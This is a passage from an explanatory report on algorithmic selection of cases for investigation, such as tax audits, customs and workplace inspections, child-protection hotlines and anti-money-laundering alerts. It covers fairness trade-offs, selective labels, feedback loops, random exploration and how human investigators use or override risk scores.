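| Chance of an error, simple model | $6.1 billion | 87% | $0.21 billion |
| Chance of an error, random forest | $3.1 billion | 96.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Predicted amount, random forest | $10.2 billion | 77% | $0.50 billion |
| True amount (perfect knowledge) | $29.4 billion | 100% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest that predicted the chance of an error was right more often than the simple model but found only half as much money. It left out the 20% of taxpayers with the highest incomes and selected mostly people on lower-middle and middle incomes. People on high incomes understate their tax more often and by larger amounts, but their errors are harder to predict. A model that ranks cases by the chance of an error therefore tends to select small errors that are easy to recognise.

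Selecting audits by the predicted amount of unpaid tax more than tripled the money found and moved audits towards people with high incomes. It also raised the share of audits that ended in dismissal from 3.5% to about 23%, so an office that judged its program by hit rate would have rejected the version that found the most tax.

Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million. Audits of the top tenth of earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so a program that ranked returns by predicted amount alone soon ran out of money, having found $2.2 billion. Ranking by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost, which is the same rule as benefit per hour, raised this to $21.1 billion. But almost all of those audits were of people with low incomes.

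The $21.1 billion is probably too high. The figures for understated tax come from research audits that check a return almost line by line, while the cost figures come from ordinary audits. Many of these examine one or two items by post and would miss some of what a full examination finds.

Audits of low earners are cheap partly because the IRS has chosen to conduct them by post, asking the taxpayer for documents and generally disallowing the claim if no reply comes. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits in which up to 75% of taxpayers lost because they did not reply, their post was undeliverable, or their response was insufficient. Some of those taxpayers may have been entitled to the money. An office that ranks cases by benefit per hour will favour these audits if it counts every unanswered letter as a success, because they take very little work. The value v in the formula should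 therefore include only findings that rest on evidence.

### How race-blind selection produced a racial gap

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record taxpayers' race. The study examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

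To do this, they estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weights every taxpayer by b and compares the two weighted averages. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as b rises from 0 to 1. If D is the true gap, the two methods approach:

D₁ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

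D₂ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Y is 1 for an audited return and B is 1 for a Black taxpayer. The covariance in the first formula is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same b. The covariance in the second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between D₁ and D₂. The researchers checked both covariances with North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that they were positive. The estimated gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%.

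Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other taxpayers, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Among claimants, the audit rate was about 3.0% for Black taxpayers and 1.0% for others. Software selected about three-quarters of the audited claims without a human review.

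Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the difference to what the IRS was looking for. Its main programme for these claimants searched for people who had claimed too much in credits. The researchers used random audits to simulate other objectives, keeping the total number of audits the same.

| How claimants are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average understated tax per audit |
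|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total understated tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total understated tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the objective reversed the gap because the two rankings prioritize different mistakes. People who overclaim credits have often claimed a child who does not meet the rules. This error appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that an unmarried person cannot claim a partner's child, even when helping to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest amounts of understated tax come from people with business income, relatively few of them Black, who report so little of it that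 they appear to qualify for the credit.

This gap depended on which kind of error the program was trying to find. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that predicting amounts rather than chances contributed to it, although that change moved audits towards high earners in the work of Black and colleagues.

Prediction errors widened the gap. It would have been 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, but was 1.75 with the simulated prediction model. Missing data may be partly responsible. The IRS uses birth records to check whether claimants are related to the children they claim, and these records more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

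Looking for all understated tax would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Their returns cost about $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other claims, so total costs would rise nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues argue that the change would still pay for itself, because the extra tax found would greatly exceed the extra cost.

Whether the IRS should make the change depends on whether it can hire more examiners. Based on the averages above, the IRS finds roughly $30 of understated tax per dollar spent on examiners under the broader objective and $180 under the narrower one. An agency with a fixed budget could therefore defend its existing priorities as efficient, although the $180 figure has the same weakness as the earlier figures for cheap postal audits. With more money, it could do the expensive audits as well. Elzayn and colleagues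 expect that, in the short term, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants and spend longer on each.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's early research supported the finding of a racial gap. That September he promised substantially fewer postal audits of people who claim the EITC and some other credits. Elzayn and colleagues also mention a plan, announced in 2023, to study whether the IRS could audit more business income by post, which would reduce the cost of the broader objective. Their data end with returns for 2018, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since.

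### Three kinds of fairness

Some people would call a ranking fair if its tips were equally reliable for every group. Others would want innocent people in every group to face the same risk of investigation. A finance ministry might prefer the ranking that recovers the most money, since everyone benefits from public services. These aims usually conflict when the rate of wrongdoing differs between groups.

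Suppose the 10,000 taxpayers from the earlier example belong to two groups of 5,000, North and South. North has 150 returns that are real cases, and South has 50. The office can do 500 audits and finds 60% of the real cases in each group. The table compares two possible splits of these audits between the groups.

| | Audits | Real cases found | Hit rate | Innocent taxpayers audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
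| **Equal hit rates** | | | | |
| North | 375 | 90 | 24% | 5.9% |
| South | 125 | 30 | 24% | 1.9% |
| **Equal burdens on the innocent** | | | | |
| North | 278 | 90 | 32% | 3.9% |
| South | 222 | 30 | 14% | 3.9% |

With equal hit rates, an honest taxpayer in North is three times as likely to face an audit as one in South. With equal burdens, the tips about people in South are much less reliable. The conflict follows from the definitions. If a group has base rate b, coverage r and hit rate q, the share of its innocent members whom the office audits is:

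f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − q)/q

If r and q are the same for both groups, f must be higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the program makes no false tips.

The office could equalise both hit rates and burdens by accepting different coverage, but it would lose many real cases. It would have to divide the 500 audits almost equally between the groups and find about as many real cases in each. South has only 50 real cases, so the office could find at most about 100 in total, compared with 120 in the table, and it would reach 100 only if the program caught every evader in South.

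Black and colleagues tested similar constraints across income groups on the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. Requiring the same coverage in each group cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. Requiring equal burdens on the innocent as well cut it to $0.5 billion. The constraints also did not hold properly among the taxpayers selected for audit, because the developers had imposed them on the model's predictions for all taxpayers, while the IRS would audit only the 0.644% at the top of the ranking. A fairness test therefore has to examine the cases that investigators would open.

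It cost only about $50 million to require directly that audit rates not fall as income rises. Predicting amounts worked even better, because it moved audits towards high earners and increased revenue. The conflict between fairness and revenue was severe when the program had a poorly chosen objective, and much of it disappeared when the objective changed.

Choosing whom to audit also involves weighing hardship, as well as equal treatment of groups. Even if audit rates were equal, an audit could freeze a low earner's refund for months when she may need it for rent, while a wealthy taxpayer could pay an accountant to deal with the letters. But a tax authority that stopped checking credits would let some people keep money they had no right to. The case against the IRS's selection is strongest where the gap in audit rates between groups was larger than the actual pattern of overclaimed credits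 could explain.

### Correcting the program or returning to human choice

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, a program that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation, before using it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in 2025. In early tests the program wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted its training examples, which reduced the difference in further tests. But in a 2023 pilot with real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

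The pilot showed that a correction that works on old files may not work on new applicants, and that removing one disparity can leave or create another, though one short pilot can't prove that such corrections always fail. The city found this out because it measured results for several groups during the pilot and was prepared to stop.

An office that ends such a project still has to choose whom to investigate, and its staff may have biases of their own. Software could not have used race directly to select EITC claimants, because the IRS did not record it. But IRS agents who deal with companies are likely to see the chief executive's race, and Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2024) examine whether this affects enforcement. Elzayn and colleagues could not rule out direct discrimination as a cause of the smaller gap among taxpayers with higher incomes, because people may help select those returns.

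Different objectives are easier to compare when a program ranks the cases. An office with a set of random audits can run several rankings on the same old returns and compare the money found, the hit rates and the burdens on each group before using any of them to choose cases. An experienced inspector's choices would be much harder to repeat under a different objective, since she may not be able to say exactly how she made them.

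## What happens to the cases the machine does not flag?

The tax office's program passes 500 returns to auditors and leaves 9,500 alone, including 80 real cases, whichever ranking the office adopts. The office's claim that a human makes every final decision is true only of the 500. If nobody else would open an unflagged return, the program alone has decided the outcome, whatever the law calls it.

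A taxpayer who receives a penalty gets a letter and can dispute the penalty. Taxpayers whose returns are not flagged get no letter and no reasons, and most are happy with that. In other fields, a miss may harm someone other than the subject of the file. A worker in a factory that inspectors never visit, or a child in a family that no social worker visits, has no decision to appeal.

### Would a person have looked otherwise?

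The defense that nobody could have looked at everything is convincing where the program replaced a lottery, but weaker where staff used to glance at every case. If a tax office can audit only 500 of 10,000 returns, 9,500 go unaudited however it chooses, and the program is responsible only for which ones they are. Under a lottery, any given return had only a 5% chance of an audit anyway. But suppose a social worker at a child protection hotline used to read each referral for two minutes, and now reads only those with high scores. Two minutes was too short for a good investigation, but an odd detail in the caller's story could still prompt a visit, and now nobody notices that detail if the referral has a low score.

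The office could also say that people did decide about the unflagged cases as a group, because its managers chose the threshold. Whether that is true depends on what the managers knew. They made a policy decision if they set the threshold knowing that about 80 evaders would fall below it, but if they never measured how many evaders the machine missed, they decided only how many audits to pay for.

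A case the machine does not flag may still reach an investigator by another route, such as a complaint from the public. Complaints help if somebody knows about the problem, has a reason to report it and can do so in time. An injured worker can telephone the inspectorate, but a customer who got a discount for paying a builder in cash will probably keep quiet. A complaint is also a separate route only if it reaches a person, rather than just adding a few points to the program's score.

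Fraud victims have every reason to complain, but their complaints can come too late. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, settles transfers in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. After a complaint, the receiving bank blocks whatever money is left in the account and returns it once it has analysed the case. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of fraud on the system, reports that this procedure returned only 8.96% of the value in accepted complaints in 2025. In one case from the central bank's training material, criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours, and the first accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes. The paying bank's program had the best chance of stopping those transfers, and once it let them through, a complaint could recover little. Even a flagged transfer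 goes through by default if no analyst resolves the alert within 30 minutes by day or 60 at night.

### Learning only from the files that somebody opened

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem using judges' bail decisions as an example. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his hearing.

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. A diagnostic test can look more or less accurate than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they chose for further examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this from 1983, and adds that the choice depends on clinicians' judgement and available resources as well as on the patients.

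Audit records alone provide very little information about coverage. Suppose the auditors judge every case correctly and confirm 120 evaders. The records would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 9,500 evaders among the unflagged returns, so coverage could be anywhere from 1.2% to 100%. Nobody believes the extremes, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the unaudited returns.

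*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate instead of a range under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded information, the choice to investigate must be unrelated to whether the case is real, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being investigated. Experienced inspectors often act on things they never write down, such as a nervous answer on the telephone, so two cases that look alike on record may differ in the way that led the inspector to open one. A program that uses only recorded information avoids that problem. But if it has a fixed threshold, cases below it have no chance of being investigated, so the office has no similar investigated cases from which to estimate how many are real.

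De-Arteaga (2018) warns that the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels. Selective labels also affect attempts to replace a program. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve. A tax office may be unable to tell that its new program is better, because the old one left alone the evaders that only the new one would flag.

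### How an early imbalance can last

Gaps in the records do more damage when an organisation trains its next model on those records. Suppose an inspectorate covers two districts, East and West, and 5% of the workplaces in each have serious violations. For historical reasons, it carries out 800 inspections in East and 200 in West.

| | Inspections | Violations found | Violations per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
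| East | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| West | 200 | 10 | 5% |

A model given only the violation counts estimates that East has 80% of the violations and recommends 800 inspections there again. On average, the 80/20 split continues indefinitely, and each year's results seem to confirm the estimate. If the inspectorate instead sent everyone to the district with the most violations found, it would stop inspecting West after one year.

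Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017) analysed this process for software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police patrols. They modelled it as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

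When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 40 red balls and 10 black ones, that distribution has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The split in a particular city may therefore drift a little before it settles, but it has no tendency to move towards 50/50.

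When the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. But if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, the 11% area receives two-thirds of the patrols only after nearly 300,000 visits.

The shift is much faster if the model forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, for 1,000 days, gradually removing old balls from the urn. The model ended up sending all patrols to the area with more crime, although the underlying rates justified sending only 56.7% of them there.

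Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the study's formula gives the 11% area 53.6% of the patrols, close to its 52.4% share of crime. This is good support for relying on complaints as another route, but the calculation assumes that reported crime rates in both areas match the true ones. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one district distrust the police and seldom call, adding their reports will not correct the model.

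### What rates per inspection can repair

The inspectorate can fix the problem in the East and West example by dividing each district's violations by its number of inspections. Both rates are 5%, so the model then recommends 500 inspections in each district.

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by filtering the data before the model receives them. If police visit one area 90% of the time, the filter discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. With this filter, the simulated urns settled near the correct split. So did the predictions of PredPol, a widely used policing program, though they remained noisy.

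Violation rates are misleading if the inspected workplaces are not typical of their districts, and inspectors usually start with the ones that look worst. Suppose that in each district the 200 most suspicious workplaces have a violation rate of 8% and the next 600 have a rate of 4%. Inspectors in East visit all 800 and find 40 violations, or 5%. Inspectors in West visit only the first 200 and find 16, or 8%. West looks more dangerous than East, although the districts are identical, because the inspectors in East went further down the list.

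Rates also don't help with kinds of workplace that nobody has inspected. They measure what inspectors recorded, which may differ from what was there. An inspector who expects trouble in East may search harder there and write up small faults that she would ignore in West. The filter has the same weakness, since Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and say that their solution may not work without that assumption.

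### Checking some cases by lot

A random sample avoids the problem of unrepresentative cases because nobody's suspicion affects the choice. Suppose the tax office audits 50 of the 9,500 unflagged returns, chosen at random. Since 80 of those 9,500 returns are real cases, the audits will find 0.4 real cases on average, and there is about a two-in-three chance that they will find none.

The program may still miss evaders even if auditors find none in 50 unflagged returns. If a share r of the unflagged returns involved evasion, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)⁵⁰. This stays above 5% until r reaches about 6%, so the result is compatible with as many as 550 missed evaders. With 120 evaders among the flagged returns, coverage could be as low as 18%.

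A useful measurement therefore takes many rounds. An estimate based on 16 discoveries has a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate, and finding 16 evaders at this rate would take about 1,900 random audits, or 38 years at 50 audits a year. The office could get an answer sooner by enlarging the slice or, if the program changes little, by pooling its results with those of other offices that use it.

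Random audits also have drawbacks. If the 50 random audits come out of the existing 500, the office gives up the 50 lowest-ranked returns it would otherwise have audited, which would have contained seven or eight real cases. Nearly all the people selected at random are honest, and they face an audit that nothing in their returns prompted.

With a slice of this size, an unflagged return has about a 1 in 190 chance of being examined by a person. That is too small for the treatment of any individual return to count as a human decision. But the slice does give managers evidence about what the threshold misses. They need that evidence to take responsibility for the threshold, especially if they want to let a program close cases on its own.

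### Finding cases and measuring misses at the same time

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS carries out about 15,000 random research audits a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, though the number has been falling. Its other audits concentrate on suspicious returns, and the IRS does not use their results for that estimate or to train its main risk model. The random audits supplied the data for the fairness studies in the previous section.

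Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the result for every return. Each selection method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and its results arrived a year late, roughly as they do in practice. All methods chose returns at random for the first two years.

Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by how much unreported tax the model predicts. It usually draws from the groups with high predictions but sometimes from the others, and it chooses at random within each group. Every return therefore has a known probability p of selection. To estimate the average for the whole population, the researchers weight each audited return by 1/p. A return with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar returns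 that were not selected.

| How the 600 returns are chosen | Unreported tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that find under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by lot | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% by lot | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
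| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as a full lottery and had almost no bias. It found about 5% less tax than selecting the cases with the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. But its estimates varied widely. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error in a single run was about 31% of the true figure, compared with 19% for selecting the highest predictions and 10% for the mixture. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might prefer the mixture. Henderson and colleagues reply that many public agencies need a method with a guarantee against bias. The errors of an unbiased method also tend to cancel out over many years. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every group can reduce the spread, but it also reduces the tax found.

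Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions raised high revenue, which is surprising because that method never deliberately explores. The researchers suggest that the predictions were noisy enough to produce a varied selection of returns by accident. They warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population.

### How much exploration is enough?

Customs data show that a purely greedy method can fail badly. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import declarations from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports, so the outcomes of shipments the model did not select were also known. In a simulation covering several years, the model could soon select only 10% of goods for inspection, and it was retrained every week on the results.

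The researchers compared a model that always selected the most suspicious goods with one that chose a tenth of its inspections at random. They measured each model's result as a share of the extra revenue that perfect selection would have secured.

| Country | Most suspicious goods only | With 10% random picks |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random picks could directly bring in only about 1% of the revenue. In country T, nearly all the improvement came from what the model learned from them. Trade there was changing quickly, and for one type of goods a new country of origin replaced the two main ones within a few years. A model trained only on inspections of goods that already looked suspicious did not learn the new pattern, even as its training data grew.

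In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with a different prediction model and added a fourth country, C. The best share of random inspections was 20% in C, 10% in T, and zero in M and N. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found gains from exploration in M and N, though of less than two percentage points. Both teams found that exploration matters greatly in T.

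An office cannot know the best share for exploration in advance, so Mai and colleagues tried a method that adjusts it every week according to how much the goods have changed and how well recent inspections went. Among goods from new importers in country T, the method secured 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1% for the model that did not explore. In country M, where trade was more stable, it secured 56% of the revenue overall, while the model without exploration secured 62%. An office with stable cases may therefore lose some revenue by exploring and get little back.

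*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar lottery for insurance claims. The insurer investigates the most suspicious claims most often, though not always, and gives even the least suspicious ones a small chance of being investigated.

### When people learn the rule

Patterns of trade also change because smugglers respond to inspections. Kim and colleagues consider importers who work out what the model looks for and avoid it. To counter this, their system chooses its exploratory inspections purely at random whenever the model's recent performance falls below a set level. This may not work in an office that inspects few goods, because the office can measure performance only on the goods it inspects, and smugglers who had learned to avoid being flagged would not appear among them.

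*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formally describes the problem that arises when a decision-maker publishes a model, people adjust to it, and the decision-maker then observes outcomes only for those whose scores pass a threshold. An enforcement agency that retrains on those outcomes alone learns mostly about people who failed to adapt.

Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. Suppose a trader gains g by cheating if nobody checks and loses F if an inspector does. Cheating pays on average if the probability of a check is below

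p = g / (g + F)

If a trader gains 1,000 by cheating and loses 4,000 if caught, the chance of being caught must be at least 20% to deter cheating. When traders can work out a fixed threshold for flagging, everyone below it has no chance of being caught, so no fine deters them. Checking a random 50 of 9,500 unflagged cases creates some risk, but it deters cheating only if the loss is about 190 times the gain. A random sample large enough to help measure misses may therefore be much too small to discourage cheating.

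The inspectorate's incentives also matter. Suppose an inspection costs 200 and catching a cheat is worth 2,000, so inspecting pays only if at least 10% of traders cheat. If the inspectorate decides afresh each day, the two sides are in balance when 10% of all traders cheat and 20% are checked. Raising the loss from 4,000 to 8,000 then reduces the checks to about 11% but leaves cheating at 10%. The inspectorate can do better by announcing a rate slightly above 20% and keeping to it, which makes cheating unprofitable. But inspectors would then find almost nothing, and a manager who judged them by their hit rate might cut the inspections that were keeping traders honest.

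Randomised patrols apply the same reasoning to places. Suppose one team of rangers can cover one of two valleys each day. A poacher's snares are worth 3 to him in the valley with more animals and 1 in the other, but nothing in the valley the rangers patrol that day. If they always patrol the richer valley, he moves to the poorer one and gets 1. If they toss a coin, he stays in the richer valley and gets 1.5 on average. If they choose at random each day, with a three in four chance of patrolling the richer valley, he averages only 0.75 in either valley. Knowing these odds does not help him as long as he cannot predict where the rangers will go on a given day.

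Researchers have field-tested poaching forecasts in parks in Uganda and Cambodia by sending rangers to areas with different levels of predicted risk. The rangers found more snares and other signs of poaching where the predicted risk was higher, which is evidence that the forecasts were useful for finding snares. To learn whether the patrols deterred poachers or only moved them, researchers would also have to measure later poaching in the areas that the rangers did not patrol.

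## Do investigators judge a flagged case for themselves?

An investigator can follow a bad tip even though other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias and harms the people she investigates. She can also set aside a good tip and spend her time on something less promising. This wastes the program's work, and the real cases she passes over go uninvestigated, like those the program never flagged.

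### What the laboratory found

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid took the action about two-thirds of the time.

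Psychologists call the first mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. In a tipping system, omission errors mostly involve the unflagged cases, which nobody examines, so an investigator's main risk is a commission error.

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cite experiments in which complex tasks and time pressure made the bias worse, and others in which it weakened when people had to account for their decisions.

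The kind of help the machine gives also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while it worked but worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This suggests that a label such as "investigate" is riskier than a score that leaves the choice open.

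The aids in such experiments are usually right. A tax auditor who finds that only 30% of her program's tips are right has more reason to doubt the next one. Laboratory results therefore cannot show which of the two mistakes working investigators make more often.

### Hotline workers who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child protection hotline decide which families an investigator should visit. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each case, which a model calculates from official records about the people involved. When the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the system labels the visit mandatory, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. These workers only choose which cases go further, but like investigators, they must decide how far to trust the machine.

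The county later discovered that a fault had entered zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores. No researcher could ethically have arranged this. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores workers should have seen and studied 11,802 referrals in which workers had a real choice.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and to about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported their choices. The agency went on to provide services in more than half of the visited cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other visited cases.

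Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They did so noticeably only at the top of the scale, where they sent investigators to 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake, which is still more than the 45% for referrals in general. Most of the errors were small, so many of the mislabeled families probably belonged just below the threshold. Even so, the figures are much better evidence that workers notice overlooked danger than that they protect families from scores that are too high.

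The workers had several advantages. They could listen to the caller's account and open the county's records, which showed the correct figures where the model had received zeros. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work afterwards will be as good at reading the raw records, but they could not answer this with their data.

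The tool moderately influenced which cases investigators visited, but they did not follow it blindly. The share of all cases they visited stayed at about 45%, while the share they visited among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory visit rose from 58% to 71%.

### A score that helped people who did not follow it

The Allegheny study could compare decisions with scores, but it had no independent measure of whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides one from a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they could investigate about 30%. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of households, but not for the rest.

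The model estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation. The team heard the full account of the call before looking up the score, and recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not the index. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or on removals into foster care, though the trial was too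 small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

Teams chose better with the tool, though not by following its scores. They investigated no more families than before, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to receive a visit than children with low ones, with or without the tool. But the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Among those they did investigate, the share with injuries that the agency discovered rose by five percentage points, from 6%. The investigators who visited the homes did not normally see the scores, so knowing a child's score probably doesn't explain why they found more injuries.

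Meeting notes suggest how the score helped. Teams that had it were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and were more likely to use words about time, such as "prior" and "new". The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's history left more attention for the current allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any score at all would have reminded teams to consider the history.

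The tool may also have corrected a bias in the teams. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were about 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when teams worked without the tool. The gap largely disappeared when teams had it. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The trial is the strongest evidence here that people can use a tip without deferring to it. The teams often went against the score and still benefited from it, so the rate at which people override a machine is hard to interpret on its own.

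### Inspectors who preferred their own list

Freedom to depart from a tip had the opposite result in a study of restaurant inspections. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) names the city as Boston. Over four two-week periods, the city's inspection department compared three ways of choosing restaurants: the inspectors' own judgement, a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and a random forest that also used Yelp reviews. Inspectors received randomly ordered lists of the restaurants that each method rated most likely to break the rules.

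*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a later draft, reports that the restaurants the two algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked. The simple average did nearly as well as the random forest. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves, so much of the gain was lost.

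Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the restaurants inspectors chose over the recommended ones were closer, were more overdue for a visit, fed more people or had more serious faults. Any of these could have been a good reason to skip a recommendation. Loyalty to restaurant owners was an unlikely explanation, since the department regularly moved inspectors to new neighbourhoods. Dislike of computers was also unlikely, because the department had not told inspectors that algorithms produced the recommendations. Some evidence suggested that inspectors rejected restaurants that did not fit their own rules of thumb about which places commit violations.

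The researchers also checked whether selective labels could explain the algorithms' apparent advantage, and found little evidence that they explained all of it. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), also concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other aims, but that outcomes did not improve.

In the earlier tax office example, 500 audits would open 120 real cases if auditors followed the program's list. If they instead follow a random half of the tips and use the other 250 audits on returns they pick themselves, with a hit rate of 8%, they open 80 real cases, 60 from the list and 20 of their own. Their own hit rate is four times the base rate, which may well convince them that their instincts are sound, even though the office opens a third fewer real cases. Replacing a tip makes sense only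 if the new case is more likely to be real, or more important, than the one it replaces.

The timing of the override may explain why Boston differs from the child protection studies. Hotline workers and screening teams had just heard an allegation that the model had not used. A Boston inspector deciding where to drive had not yet seen the kitchen, and may have known little about it beyond what was in the records. Discretion is more useful after a person has gathered new evidence. An office could therefore require inspectors to follow the list closely when choosing whom to visit, but leave them entirely free to find nothing wrong once they arrive.

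### A bank that tried both arrangements

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank that tested two ways of using the same model to detect money laundering. Between 70 and 100 fixed rules generated alerts about suspicious payments. Across the industry, over 90% of such alerts are false. The model scored alerts from some of the simpler rules on a scale of 1 to 100.

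In one version, the bank automatically closed the alerts with the lowest scores, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. Investigators never saw the closed alerts, though a separate team checked them during testing. In the other version, planners and investigators saw every alert, rated high, medium or low, and an investigator made every decision.

The rating affected how people worked, even though the second version seems to give them more control. One investigator said that knowing the rating "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought a low rating might help some colleagues and bias others. A planner who used the scores did not know what they meant. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators risk putting little effort into low-scoring alerts and more into high-scoring ones.

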